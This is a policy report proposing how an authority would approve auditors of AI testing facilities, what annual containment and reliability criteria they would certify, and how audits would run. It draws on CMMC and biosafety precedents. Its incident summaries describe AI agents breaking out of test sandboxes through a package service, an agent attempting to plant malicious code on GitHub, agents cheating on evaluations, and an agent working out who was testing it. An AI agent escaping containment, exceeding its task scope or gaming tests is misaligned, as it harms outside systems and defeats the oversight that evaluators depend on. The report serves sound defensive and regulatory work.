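The Inspector General's auditors reviewed the files of 11 of the 48 firms. All 11 had met ten of the 12 requirements. The Cyber AB could not produce signed agreements for two firms, possibly because it had lost them when it changed computer systems. It also had not verified that the quality control leads at four firms held the required certificates. The Cyber AB's chief executive said it had not strictly enforced the certificate rule because it did not think quality control leads needed technical skills. Department officials said they had told the Cyber AB about the rule, but nobody had put it in writing.

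The check on staffing was worse. When a firm listed someone as an employee, the Cyber AB asked for a business email address and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format. People can keep a working address after leaving a company, and an address does not show what job they do. The audit did not examine whether unqualified people later assessed contractors, but this check would probably not have stopped them.

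The auditors also watched the department's assessors test three applicants. They disagreed with two of the passes, both times over a requirement to disable accounts after a set period of inactivity. One applicant had set no period, and the assessors had accepted this because the firm had only two employees. The other had set a period for individual accounts but not for group accounts. Under the programme's rules, both firms should have failed. The department conceded the first case and disputed the second.

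Three bodies shared the approval process, and nobody checked the whole process. The department replied that it would rely on the Cyber AB's compliance with ISO/IEC 17011. The Inspector General did not accept this, because the standard does not cover the department's own steps and compliance was not due until December 2026 at the earliest. When the audit came out, five of its ten recommendations were unresolved.

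### The application file

SB 813 requires an applicant to submit its qualifications, its proposed methods, information on each of the published criteria, and documents that let the agency check all this. The licensing plan in the FRONTIER bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, goes into more detail. Together, with some additions from CMMC, they make a workable file for someone who wants to audit AI testing facilities:

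- The methods, tools and measurements for each kind of check. For example, the applicant would explain how it establishes that no test machine can reach the internet.
- The procedure for telling an operator what to fix and for confirming that it has done so.
- A plan for keeping the methods up to date as models and facilities change. The authority can test this by asking what the applicant changed after the Hugging Face breach.
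- Every subcontractor, with the part of the audit it would do and the qualifications of its staff.
- The qualifications and roles of the applicant's own staff, with employment records or contracts.
- Sources of funding, owners, and past and present work for AI companies.
- Past audit reports with the clients' secrets removed, any accreditation certificates, and proof of insurance.

In the document review, an official checks that the file is complete and confirms the main facts with someone other than the applicant. For example, an employer can confirm that a person works there, and an accreditation body can confirm that a certificate is current. Most of CMMC's known failures occurred in this kind of clerical checking. The authority should write down every requirement before it takes the first application, so that nobody has to rely on what an official said in a meeting.

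### What accreditation can show

Many applicants will hold accreditation under an international standard. ISO and IEC, which publish these standards, have separate ones for different kinds of work, but none was written for AI testing facilities.

| Standard | Whose work it covers | Where it fits | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Auditors that run their own technical tests, and facilities that measure models | Containment: a laboratory can measure a model accurately on a network that leaks |
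| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which examine something and judge it against requirements | The facility audit itself | Whether the requirements include the right checks for an AI testing facility |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify management systems; 42006 adds rules for AI management systems | Audits of an operator's policies, responsibilities and internal reviews | Whether the test machines match the policies |
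| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The specialist body that judges auditors | The facility, and how well a particular audit team finds faults |

ISO/IEC 17020 is the best fit, and CMMC uses it for similar work. An auditor that scans networks or runs agents to see whether they can escape should also meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, which covers whether a test method gives valid results. A firm accredited only to certify AI management systems is the applicant most likely to cause confusion, because its certificate has "AI" in the title but its auditors may never have examined a container or a network boundary.

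The reviewer also needs to check the scope of a firm's accreditation. Accreditation under 17020 for inspecting lifts, for example, would show that the firm keeps good records and manages conflicts of interest, but not that it understands networks.

### Checking people and methods

After reviewing the paperwork, officials interview the people who would lead the audits. A good way is to ask the lead auditor about one of the applicant's past reports: how the team reached each finding, what it did not have time to check, and what the client disputed. Someone who did the work can answer these questions easily. The officials should also pick a few of the proposed methods and ask the applicant to demonstrate them.

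The authority might not employ anyone who can judge an applicant's answers. Under the FRONTIER bill, expert panels would advise on issuing and revoking licences. This is sensible, but the experts will often work for AI companies or for rival auditors, so the authority should ask about their ties to each applicant and keep the final decision for itself.

### A practical examination

CMMC tests a firm's own network, and the firm's individual assessors take exams, but none of the 12 requirements makes the firm inspect another organization's network while an examiner watches. An AI authority needs such a test more than the Defense Department does, because few applicants will have a record of facility audits to judge them by. No government appears to run one for auditors of AI facilities, so the design below is a proposal.

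The authority builds a small demonstration facility with 20 test machines, a package service, a monitoring system, credentials and written procedures. A few people play the operator's engineers and on-call staff. The facility doesn't need a dangerous model, since a harmless script can produce the same traffic a working agent would.

The examiners then plant faults, and the 2026 incidents are a good basis for the first set. In this set, one machine has a live internet connection, although according to the documents none does. The package service forwards requests to outside addresses. Many runs share one credential, and alerts go to someone who has no power to stop a run. To identify applicants who report everything unusual as a fault, the examiners also include sound arrangements that look suspicious, such as an open network port that leads only to a logging server.

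The applicant gets three days on site, the right to question staff and the documents that a real operator would supply. The authority draws the team by lot from the people named in the application, so the applicant can't send its two best auditors to every examination. The team submits draft findings, the pretend operator replies, and the examiners mark the final report.

Suppose that the facility has 60 controls, of which 48 are sound and 12 are faulty. Four of the faults are critical because they could let an agent reach an outside system. To pass, an applicant must find all four critical faults and at least six of the eight lesser ones, and must raise no more than five false alarms. Three applicants get these results (all the numbers are invented):

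| Applicant | Critical faults found (of 4) | Lesser faults found (of 8) | Share of all faults found | False alarms (of 48 sound controls) | Correct findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 83% | 3 (6%) | 10 of 13 | Pass |
| B | 3 | 8 | 92% | 0 | 11 of 11 | Fail |
| C | 4 | 8 | 100% | 18 (38%) | 12 of 30 | Fail |

Applicant B found more faults than A and raised no false alarms, but it missed the machine with the internet connection. An operator that relied on B's report would have run hacking tests on an open network. C found every fault, but 18 of its 30 findings were wrong. An operator would waste a lot of time on those 18 and might then dismiss a real fault.

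False alarms will make up a larger share of the findings at a real site if it has fewer faults. Suppose A audits a facility with 200 controls, four of them faulty, and performs as it did in the examination. It would find about three of the four faults and raise about 12 false alarms, so roughly four out of five of its findings would be wrong. A limit of five false alarms in the examination is therefore probably too generous, and auditors should have to reproduce a fault before reporting it.

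Luck also affects the result. If the chances of finding each fault are independent, a weak applicant with a 70% chance of finding any given critical fault will find all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). A good applicant with a 90% chance per fault will find all four only 66% of the time. The authority could distinguish between them better by planting eight critical faults and permitting one miss. The weak applicant would then pass that part about 26% of the time and the good one 81% of the time. However, the examination would take longer, and an approved auditor may have missed a critical fault.

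Even a long examination covers only faults the examiners have thought of, not unknown flaws like the one the agents at OpenAI exploited. Applicants will also tell one another what they saw, so the examiners need new faults for each examination.

### Security vetting

An approved auditor will hold plans of test networks, lists of their weaknesses and perhaps credentials for systems where models run without safeguards. Thieves would value all of this, and they already target organisations that do this kind of work. METR, for example, had an access key stolen.

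CMMC has three checks that an AI authority could copy. Everyone who takes part in an assessment undergoes a government background investigation. The firm is reviewed for foreign ownership or influence, and government assessors test its network. These checks are slow, so officials should start them when the application arrives. The results may still come in after the practical examination.

CMMC's background check is meant to ensure that firms are American-owned, but a smaller country that insisted on domestic ownership might have no firms left to approve. It could instead let foreign firms audit only the less sensitive facilities, or require them to keep all audit records on the operator's premises.

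### Decision, conditions and renewal

The FRONTIER bill would let the government license an applicant only after finding that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The government would also have to find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. Taken literally, the second finding is nearly impossible to make, because an auditor can't force a developer to remove a danger it reports. An authority for testing facilities could make the more modest finding that the applicant reliably detects a published list of faults and reports them accurately.

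Before the authority approves an applicant, an official who took no part in the assessment should check that the file contains evidence for every requirement. The Inspector General recommended this kind of check for CMMC. If the authority refuses approval, it should give its reasons in writing and allow an appeal. The appeal procedure should be in place before the first refusal.

Approval should come with conditions. The authority should state which kinds of facility and which checks the auditor may certify, and name the people who may lead the work. The auditor should have to report any change of ownership, funding or lead staff within 15 business days. This requirement extends CMMC's rule on foreign ownership. The authority could also send an observer to the first two audits. SB 813 adds an annual report on the auditor's standards and methods, any changes in its governance or funding that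 affect its independence, and anything in the application that is no longer correct.

The last stage is renewal, which CMMC requires every three years. The Inspector General found that firms had to pass the network test again but that the process did not include a review of the other requirements. In three years a firm can run into financial trouble, come under foreign ownership or lose all its certified staff. The department replied that the renewal process was the same as the first approval and agreed to have this documented. For AI facilities, three years is also too long between practical tests, because new models can make an auditor's methods outdated, as happened with AISI's risk judgement. A full renewal every two years, with a new practical examination, would be reasonable.

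### The objection that there are no standards

Critics of audit laws argue that nobody can approve auditors yet because there are no standards to assess them against. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, told Illinois legislators in May that SB 315 would force companies to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk penalties. It wanted the audit requirement removed, or at least delayed until a study had shown that the necessary standards and auditors could exist. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations similarly called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no standard audit procedures or rules of conduct for auditors. A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes the letter.

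These groups represent businesses that would have to pay for audits, but much of what they say is correct. There is no agreed method for deciding whether a frontier model poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and two competent auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions. But in its letter the Chamber also calls for certified professionals who work to clear standards and face consequences for misconduct. An approval scheme is supposed to produce auditors like these, so the letter is a better argument against using unvetted auditors than against having an approval scheme.

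The objection is much weaker for testing facilities than for models, because an auditor can check many things hands-on, such as whether a credential still works after a test ends or whether an alert reaches someone who can stop the run. Security auditors already make similar checks elsewhere, and many of CMMC's 110 requirements would apply to testing facilities with little change.

An authority could therefore begin by approving auditors to certify only network boundaries, credentials, record-keeping and emergency procedures, leaving out harder questions such as whether the monitoring would catch a model that was trying to avoid it. It could also make the first approvals provisional. CMMC again offers a precedent, since the Cyber AB temporarily authorised some provisional assessors, who carried out formal assessments and suggested improvements to the assessment guide. For AI facilities, a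 provisional approval might last 18 months, with an observer at every audit and the word "provisional" on every certificate.

This answer is incomplete because the first scopes leave out the harder questions, which matter most as models become more capable. Customers may also read a certificate for network boundaries as a promise that the whole facility is safe. Provisional approval would not resolve NetChoice's complaint about fairness if a company could be fined for failing to meet an unwritten standard, so the authority would have to limit penalties to criteria it had already published.

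Provisional arrangements also tend to last longer than planned. The Cyber AB's original contract required it to obtain accreditation under ISO/IEC 17011 by 30 April 2023. It missed that date, and the department later moved the deadline to December 2026 at the earliest. An AI authority could guard against this by making provisional approvals expire on a fixed date that it cannot extend, but it would then risk having no auditors if the standards were late.

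Written standards would not end the disagreements either, as the dispute over inactive accounts at the Defense Department shows. Whoever sets the first practical examination will also not have passed one. The authority could test itself by having two teams each build a demonstration facility with planted faults and then inspect the other's. If either team missed many of the faults, the authority would not be ready to examine anyone else.

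## Setting the criteria for the annual certificate

An annual certificate for an AI testing facility should cover twelve areas. Eight concern whether the facility can contain and supervise the models it tests, and four whether its test results are reliable. In each area the operator makes a specific claim, such as "no test machine can reach the internet", and the auditor decides whether the evidence supports it. No government appears to have published such criteria. The criteria proposed here draw on recent security guidance from the United States and Britain, and on the yearly checks at American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

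### Guidance published so far

The main American guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October 2026 by NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agencies responsible for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI" because a recent executive order required them to. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where people test AI models.

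According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to give an agent only the access its task requires and to use single-use machines where possible. Any outside connection should go through a monitored gateway with a strict allowlist of addresses the agent may contact. Operators should also plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. The agencies want independent external auditors to assess controls and monitoring, but they do not explain how to approve them.

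AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, before resuming its highest-risk tests, the British institute tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. AISI's earlier *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers a useful way to describe how isolated a test is, based on which tools the model can use, how well the host computer is protected from it, and which outside systems it can contact over the network.

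Industry has published less. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers how capable at hacking a model must be before it needs more safeguards. The Forum does not appear to have issued guidance on securing test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly published accounts of their own incidents with lists of fixes. The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, apparently in November.

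The American and British publications contain useful advice for operators, but an auditor also needs a test and a pass mark. Without these, two auditors could easily disagree over whether an allowlist of 400 addresses is strict.

### Prescribed controls and required outcomes

An authority can write a criterion as a prescribed control, which the operator must carry out, or as a required outcome, which the operator must achieve but by any means it chooses. For example, "Destroy each test machine after one run" is a prescribed control, and the matching outcome is "nothing an agent does in one run can affect a later one".

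Prescribed controls are easier to check. The operator knows what to build, a small facility doesn't have to invent its own security, and two auditors looking at the same machine will usually agree. But the rules go out of date, and an operator can follow all of them and still have a leak. They also penalise an operator that has found a better method. An outcome rule avoids these problems because it concerns what the public cares about. However, an auditor can't observe an outcome like "no agent can escape", and can only try some escape routes and report that they were closed.

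Either kind of rule could have failed at OpenAI. A rule against connecting test containers directly to the internet would have made no difference, because the agents went through the package service. OpenAI would have breached an outcome rule, but an auditor might well have missed the breach, because the agents used flaws nobody knew about. A more specific rule, requiring a package store that has no live internet connection and is refilled by staff by hand, would probably have worked, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

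The law should probably state the required outcome, and the authority should publish a list of tests that count as evidence for it. The authority can then revise the tests every year without going back to the legislature. It should prescribe controls only where a test would reveal little, such as how long to keep logs. American biosafety regulators work roughly this way.

### The yearly checks at biological laboratories

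The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the US health and agriculture departments, regulates laboratories that hold organisms and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. eCFR's *§ 73.12 Biosafety* sets the outcome by requiring a laboratory's procedures to be "sufficient to contain" the agent or toxin. It also requires a written biosafety plan, a yearly review of the plan and at least one documented drill a year.

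Inspectors and laboratories could easily disagree about what is "sufficient to contain", so the programme also publishes tests. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2014) covers laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest, where air has to flow inwards so that it can't carry anything out. Before a laboratory opens, someone with ventilation expertise tests what happens when an exhaust fan fails, when the supply and exhaust fans both lose power, and when the power returns. The laboratory passes if no air from inside travels all the way past the containment boundary. A brief, weak rise in pressure does not count as a failure by itself, and the tester may repeat the test while holding a smoke stick at the base of the closed door to see which way the air moves.

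A level 3 laboratory has to repeat the failure test only after a major change, such as a new fan or reprogrammed controls, or a major problem, such as alarms that don't work. Every year, however, it must carry out a list of 11 simpler checks. Most of these have a reasonable counterpart at an AI testing facility:

| Check at a level 3 laboratory | When | Counterpart at an AI testing facility |
|---|---|---|
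| Gauges agree with the airflow that staff observe, and air flows inwards | Every year | The network monitor records the traffic that the auditor generates |
| Alarms work | Every year | Harmless planted events raise alerts |
| No unsealed openings, cracks or breaks | Every year | No unlisted connections |
| Safety cabinets and any exhaust filters have current certificates | Every year | Containers and gateways have the approved settings |
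| Decontamination systems work | Every year | Staff delete machines and cancel credentials after a run |
| Air stays inside when fans or power fail | Before opening, then after major changes or problems | The gateway blocks all traffic when it or the monitor crashes |

The Federal Select Agent Program's checklist for inspectors writes each item as a statement with three boxes, "Yes", "No" and "N/A". An AI authority should copy this format, because whoever drafts a criterion then has to decide what would count as a "No".

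Level 4 laboratories handle organisms that spread easily through the air, cause severe or fatal disease and typically have no vaccine or treatment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2023) requires them to repeat the failure tests every year and defines "annual" as every 365 days. Without that definition, an operator could have one audit in January and the next in December of the following year, 23 months later. AI testing facilities should follow the level 4 rule even when their tests are less dangerous, because crashing a gateway on purpose is much less disruptive than shutting down a laboratory's ventilation.

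Biosafety is a good model for what to check each year but not for who should check it, because outside auditors do not carry out its annual checks. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2019), the laboratory's own "Responsible Official" must make sure that someone inspects each registered space every year. Government inspectors come separately and sometimes unannounced. The program's annual report lists 196 inspections in 2024 for 230 registered organisations, with a comprehensive review typically every three years.

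Passing a network test is also weaker evidence of containment than passing a biological laboratory's airflow test, because an agent with a difficult task may try hundreds of routes, while air does not search for a way out. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, reports that the American guidance advises operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

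Biological laboratories also change more slowly than AI testing facilities, and their staff know more about what they are containing. The programme approved 960 amendments to registrations in 2024, about four per organisation, and only 50 changed a building, room or suite. Irregular, by contrast, runs thousands of simulations in a few days. Laboratories choose their containment level from an organism's known properties, but AI facilities often run tests because nobody yet knows what the model can do. Operators will sometimes have to guess, and they should contain a new model as if it were more capable than the last one.

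Laboratories that make these checks still have accidents. Registered organisations reported 83 releases in 2024, though the programme counts a worker's exposure inside the laboratory as a release, and none of the cases led to illness or spread outside. Newly certified AI facilities are unlikely to have a better record.

### The criteria

The table lists proposed criteria. The time limits and percentages are starting points, and the authority should revise them after the first year of audits.

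| Area | The operator's claim | Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | "Our plan shows every machine in the facility and every connection across its boundary." | Network plan, gateway settings, the auditor's own connection attempts | The auditor finds no unlisted connection, and every attempt to contact an unlisted address, or to do something forbidden at a listed one, fails |
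| Accounts and credentials | "Each run has its own credentials, which open only what its task needs and stop working when it ends." | Live credentials, permission settings, cancellation records | No two runs share a credential; services outside the task's list refuse it; an hour after the run, every service refuses it |
| Model weights and hazardous test material | "We know where every copy is, and who has opened or moved it." | Inventory, storage searches, access and transfer records | Inventory and storage match in both directions, and every access and transfer since the last audit has an authorised person's name against it |
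| Monitoring and logs | "We watch every run live, and agents cannot alter the records." | Planted events, log settings, a deliberate shutdown of the monitor | A person acknowledges every planted event within 15 minutes; an account with the agent's permissions cannot change a log; all runs stop within 5 minutes of the monitor failing |
| Stopping a test | "The person on duty can stop any run, or all of them, without asking anyone." | Written authority, an unannounced drill | Within 10 minutes of the decision, every process from the runs has ended and every outside connection has closed |
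| Contractors' configurations | "We have described the environment correctly to our customer and to the model." | Configuration sheet signed by both companies, task prompts, checks on live machines | Every statement about internet access, permitted targets and safeguards matches the live machine; no fictional target has the name or address of a real one |
| Staff authority and training | "Someone trained to stop a test is on duty whenever one is running." | Rotas, run times, training records, demonstrations | The rota names such a person for every hour with an active run, and each one the auditor picks completes the stop procedure without help |
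| Incident reporting | "We record every incident and near miss, and we report incidents on time." | Alerts, transcripts, incident log, notices sent | Every event that meets the published definition is in the log, and the authority and affected outsiders received notice of every incident within 72 hours of its discovery |
| Version control | "We can reconstruct how we produced each result." | Run records, a rebuilt environment | Each record gives the versions of the model, task, prompt and tools, the safeguard settings, the budget and the approver; staff can rebuild the environment from it |
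| Repeatability | "A repeat gives the same result, allowing for chance." | A second set of runs | The two success rates differ by no more than chance would produce 99% of the time |
| Leaked test items | "The model had not seen the tasks or answers, and it did not cheat." | Custody records, searches of the web and of training data, transcripts | The operator has searched for every task, and its score leaves out every task with a match and counts no cheating run as a success |
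| Room to perform | "A low score reflects the model and not our set-up." | Known solutions, transcripts of failed runs, runs with a larger budget | A known solution works for every task in the same environment; faults in the set-up caused no more than 1 in 20 of the failures examined; the report calls the score a minimum if doubling the budget raises it by more than chance |

These conditions leave less to judgement than the guidance does, but auditors could still disagree about whether a near miss meets the definition or whether an agent cheated. The authority should publish its decisions on such cases so that later auditors can follow them.

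#### Containment and supervision

The operator draws the facility's boundary and may draw it too narrowly. If OpenAI had left its package service off the plan, the rest of the network would have looked sealed off from the internet. The criteria should therefore define the facility to include every system that a test machine can contact directly and every system that controls the test machines. The package service would then fall inside the boundary, and the operator would have to list and justify the service's internet connection.

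The allowlist also has to specify what an agent may do at each address, such as downloading files but not creating accounts or posting messages. The agent at AISI that tried to plant malicious code did so on GitHub, a code-sharing platform that could reasonably be on an allowlist because so many tools are there. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and has said that staff will now have to justify internet access each time.

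The audit of model weights and hazardous material, such as working attack code, starts with an inventory. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Annual Inspection Guidance* allows a full count or spot checks. Of the nine losses that laboratories reported to the programme in 2024, eight were due to record-keeping problems, so an auditor should expect many discrepancies to be harmless. A count is weaker evidence for files than for vials because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the auditor also has to read the transfer records. If a facility uses a developer's model through an access key and holds no weights, the auditor marks the part on weights "N/A".

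AISI's staff took about an hour to contain the July incident, including the time they spent working out what had happened. The proposed time limits are stricter, allowing 15 minutes for someone to acknowledge an alert and 10 minutes to carry out a decision to stop, but they set no fixed limit on the time taken to make that decision. A fixed limit there would encourage staff either to stop every test at the first alert or to decide too quickly that nothing is wrong. An operator could instead have the system pause a run automatically until someone has reviewed it.

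The condition on contractors covers two faults at Irregular. Prompts wrongly stated that models had no internet access, and a fictional target had the same domain name as a real website. A script can check every prompt for both before a run starts. The customer should receive the results, because an auditor who visits once a year will see only a small fraction of the environments a contractor builds.

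The authority needs its own definition of a reportable incident. In the American guidance, a "control incident" involves "significant uninstructed actions" by an agent that compromise the operator's controls. "Significant" is open to dispute, as Google showed when it decided that its models' intrusions did not warrant disclosure. "Uninstructed" excludes cases in which an attacker has misled the agent with hidden instructions, according to the National Law Review. Engineers may classify those cases separately, but the harm to the owner of the damaged computer is the same. A simpler definition would count any action against a system or person outside the task's written scope, whatever caused it.

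#### Reliable results

Version control matters most when someone finds a fault later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises the question of whether an evaluator that discovers after three months that it set up a test incorrectly could tell each customer if their runs were affected. An operator with complete run records can look up the answer. Anthropic, by contrast, had to search its old runs to find out how far its problem went.

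A test of repeatability has to allow for chance, because agents do not behave identically each time. Suppose a model solved a task in 40 of 100 runs. If the true rate is 40% and the operator does another 100 runs, the difference between the two results has a standard error of √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 7 percentage points. The difference will be within 2.58 standard errors, or 18 points, 99% of the time, so a second result between 22% and 58% would pass. With only 10 runs in each set, the range would widen to 56 points either way, and almost any result would pass.

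Even with 100 runs, the check would usually miss a real drop from 40% to 30%. Narrowing the range to 5 points would take nearly 1,300 runs in each set, which is a lot for one task. A 95% range would be narrower without more runs, but an auditor who repeated 20 sound tests would then have a 64% chance of wrongly failing at least one, compared with 18% for a 99% range.

A model can also score well without the ability a test is meant to measure if it saw the answers in training or looks them up. The American centre behind the October guidance, called CAISI until recently, has found agents using their tools to cheat and has built software to search its old transcripts for more cases. One remedy for leaks is to use tasks that no developer has seen, and ExecutiveGov reports that in July NIST launched a testing programme with sequestered data. A contractor usually can't search a developer's training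 data, so if the developer won't search it, the auditor should leave the area off the certificate.

Scores can also be too low. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Running a known solution through the environment first would help show that the task is possible, but someone also has to read the prompt to catch errors like this.

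An operator could easily pass the containment criteria by taking away an agent's tools, but the test would then show little about what the model can do. This is a good reason to put containment and reliability on the same certificate. The two will sometimes conflict, particularly over internet access. When they do, the operator should put containment first and report the score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

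### A specimen certificate

The auditor should not issue a certificate while the facility fails the criteria for its boundary, monitoring or ability to stop a test. The operator could have 30 days to correct lesser faults, such as gaps in training records. The Federal Select Agent Program also gives laboratories 30 days, unless they agree to a longer corrective plan.

The specimen below is for an invented contractor that runs hacking tests and holds no model weights.

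| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Facility | Cyber test range 2, operated by Example Evaluations Ltd |
| Auditor | Specimen Audit LLP, designated by the approving authority for network and evaluation audits |
| Dates | We examined the facility from 12 to 23 April 2027, and its records from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027. This certificate expires on 22 April 2028. |
| Statement | On the dates of our examination, the facility met Edition 1 of the authority's criteria within the scope and exclusions below. |
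| Scope | Hacking tests in environment types A and B, on models that the operator reaches through a developer's access key, with internet access off or limited to allowlist 14 |
| Exclusions | Tests with open internet access; biological and chemical tests; the cloud provider's data centre; custody of model weights, as the facility holds none; leaked test items, because the developers did not search their training data; software flaws unknown on 23 April 2027 |
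| Basis | We tested a sample of machines and runs. The annex lists the sample, the results and any faults that the operator corrected during the audit. |
| Conditions | The operator must report the changes and incidents on the authority's list, keep run records for two years, and show this certificate only in full. The authority may suspend it. |
| Models | This certificate concerns the facility. It is not evidence that any model tested there is safe to release or use. |

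The certificate expires 365 days after the last day of the examination. If the year ran from the date of issue, an auditor who took three months to write the report would give the operator three extra months. The certificate itself lists the exclusions because few readers will open the annex. A customer who wants a test with open internet access can see at once that this certificate doesn't cover it.

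### No statement that a model is safe

The last line of the specimen is there because developers will want to advertise that they tested a model at a certified facility, which could be true of a very dangerous model. Tests at a properly working facility may show that a model can break into a bank, and the certificate is then a reason to believe that result.

A good result at a certified facility would not show the model was safe either. The tests cover a limited set of tasks, and customers may later give the model different tools or much more time. A model might also behave differently if it recognised it was in a test. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent in an isolated environment worked out the name of the institute and the identity of one of its human operators. This does not show that the agent changed its behaviour, but it makes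 that possibility harder to dismiss, and no check of the network would rule it out.

The decision to release a model also depends on how much risk the public should accept in exchange for its benefits. An auditor who knows about networks and test methods has no particular authority on that question. If the certificate appeared to cover it, a developer could present the release decision as a technical finding, when it belongs to the developer's board or a regulator.

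A customer can learn from the certificate which kinds of test the facility was fit to run and when someone last checked, though a customer or politician might reasonably complain that a certificate with so many exclusions is of little use. A biological laboratory's certificate of registration is similarly limited. It allows work with particular organisms under stated conditions, and nobody takes it as evidence that those organisms are harmless. People already know that anthrax is dangerous, but they can't be expected to know whether a new AI model is, so the facility's certificate has to state that it doesn't show the models tested there are safe.

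## Carrying out the annual audit

An annual audit of a testing facility would probably take two or three months, with about two weeks on site. The auditors would first agree on the scope and their access with the operator, read its documents and interview its staff. They would then check the machines, watch a live test and run a stop drill. Finally, they would grade their findings, let the operator correct errors of fact, decide on the certificate and write the report. This proposed procedure draws on the FRONTIER bill, recent research into auditing AI developers and the few outside reviews that AI companies have allowed.

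Harbour Evaluations, an invented contractor used here as an example, runs hacking tests for two AI developers. It has 200 configurations, each a saved set of network rules, tools, credentials and prompts that staff use to start test machines.

### Agreeing the scope

The scope lists the sites, systems, kinds of test and dates that the audit covers. The operator knows the facility best, so it usually proposes the list, and it may leave out a weak part deliberately or by oversight. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it examined but wrong about the organisation's overall risk. This can happen when the auditors look only at the most visible or best-behaved system, or when someone changes a tool or filter after the auditors have tested it.

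Harbour proposes an audit of its main range, which has 160 configurations. The auditors ask for the cloud provider's bills and a list of every run in the past year. These show that a fifth of the runs took place on an overflow range, which has another 40 configurations and is used when the main range is busy. The auditors add the overflow range to the scope. Harbour could have excluded it only by agreeing not to run the certified kinds of test there.

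### What the auditors may see

Without a legal right of access, auditors depend on the operator's goodwill. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims but describes using them "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the developer.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER bill would give both annual compliance auditors and licensed IVOs timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. A developer could make the annual auditors read documents on its premises and could restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. IVOs would have stronger rights, because the developer's security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored" and an IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The annual auditors would have to describe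 their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, but would have no explicit duty to disclose what they could not see. A law on facilities should copy the IVO rules, because readers can't judge a clean report without knowing what the auditors could not see.

Harbour has good reasons to restrict its auditors. Its network plans would help a thief, and its tasks would lose their value if a developer trained a model on the answers. Auditors can still work under safeguards such as on-site reading rooms, escorts, personnel screening, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of which files a visitor opened. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the safeguards that other industries already use.

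A ban on copying is more of a problem, because nobody could check the findings later. Harbour could keep sealed copies of the evidence, and the auditors could take away each file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Someone doing a back-check could then open the sealed copies and use the fingerprints to confirm that they are unchanged.

Harbour should not be able to choose the sample, have managers sit in on the interviews or insist on advance notice of the drill. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards allow. In a facility audit, this would mean marking the affected criterion as failed. If a law or a customer's contract actually prevents access, the auditors can list the area as an exclusion on the certificate.

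### Levels of access and assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Audits at higher levels take longer, rely less on the company's word and rule out more kinds of error. The costs below are their own very uncertain estimates, and the last column gives what they expected in January 2026.

| Level | Time | Typical access | What the audit can still miss | Cost | When feasible |
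|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, some internal information, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, past incidents, staff from several teams | Faults in whatever the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
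| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and decisions, and internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same for several independent teams, plus short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

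These levels describe audits of a whole company. A facility audit covers much less, so it should be quicker and cheaper, though nobody appears to have published an estimate. The evidence it requires is closest to that of AAL-2, where auditors base their conclusions mainly on what they have checked themselves. As at AAL-2, the main weakness would be that auditors are much more likely to catch sloppiness than determined deception. An authority can, however, combine measures from different levels. Brundage and colleagues list short-notice inspections only at AAL-4, but unannounced visits to a test range cost little, and biological laboratories already receive them.

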